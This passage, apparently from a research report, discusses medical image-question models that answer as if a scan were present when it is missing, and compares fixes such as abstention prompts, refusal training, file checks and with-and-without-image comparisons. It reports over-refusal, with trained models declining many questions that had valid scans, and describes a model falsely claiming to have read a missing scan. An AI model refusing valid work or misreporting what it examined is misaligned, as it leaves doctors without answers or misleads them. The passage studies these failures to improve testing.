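Telling the original Qwen model to abstain when appropriate also reduced mirages, to 7%, but the model then refused 38% of questions with correct images. A separate program that rejected poorly matching images prevented mirages about as well as training did. However, it left fewer correct answers on valid images (38%, compared with 45% for the trained model and 55% for the original), because a filter can only discard answers, not improve them.

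### Checking outside the model

Software can detect a missing image without asking the model. Before sending a question, it can check that the request contains an image file, that the file opens, and that its pixels are not all the same colour. It can also compare the patient number on the scan with the one on the request. If the prompt mentions the number of attachments, the software should count the actual files, because a false line about attachments made mirages more common in the experiments on chat applications.

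This check is most useful when failures are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 scans fail to upload and leave a blank canvas. A model with Qwen's average rates after training would catch nearly all five, but it would also refuse about 147 of the 995 questions with valid scans. A file check would catch the same five with almost no false alarms. Training is still useful because a file check wouldn't detect a wrong scan filed under the right patient number, or a scan too blurred to read.

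Another check is to run the model with and without the image and compare the results. This doubles the computation but can reveal a conflict between the image and the text that the answer doesn't show. In the earlier example, a note at +5 and a scan at −3 gave the same probability of "no fluid" as a note at +2 with no scan. Removing the scan raises the total from +2 to +5 in the first case and leaves it at +2 in the second. A program with access to the model's probabilities could use this difference to warn the doctor that the note and the scan disagree, even though the answer is "no" with and without the scan.

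If the output for a single patient doesn't change without the image, the result is ambiguous, because the scan may have arrived but contained little relevant evidence. Comparing outputs over many patients tests the whole system. A hospital could rerun a sample of cases with the same notes but with the image omitted, scrambled or replaced by a similar one with a different answer, as Zafar and colleagues did. Replacement images with the same answer would serve as the control.

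### Supplied reasoning with a poor image

None of these experiments tests a remedy on supplied reasoning and a degraded image together. Deng and colleagues varied the text but left the images intact. Ahmed and colleagues blurred correct images, but their prompts had no supplied reasoning. Refusals rose from 22% to 75% in their model that had only the refusal training. Refusing is sensible when the image is illegible and the model has no other basis for an answer.

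The right response is less obvious when the prompt includes a note. If the note reads "no fluid" and the scan is missing, a useful answer would be that the note reports no fluid but there is no scan to confirm it. Support completion trains the model to decline, and the fine-tuning on false passages trains it to give the answer, but neither trains it to identify the source of its answer. The remedies could also interfere with each other, since a model trained to discount text might reject a true note when the scan is too blurred to use instead.

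A suitable test would pair each note condition (true, false or absent) with each scan condition (clear, blurred, missing or wrong). It would need to score the model's answer separately from its report about the scan. Otherwise, a model that copied a true note and falsely reported reading a missing scan would get full marks.
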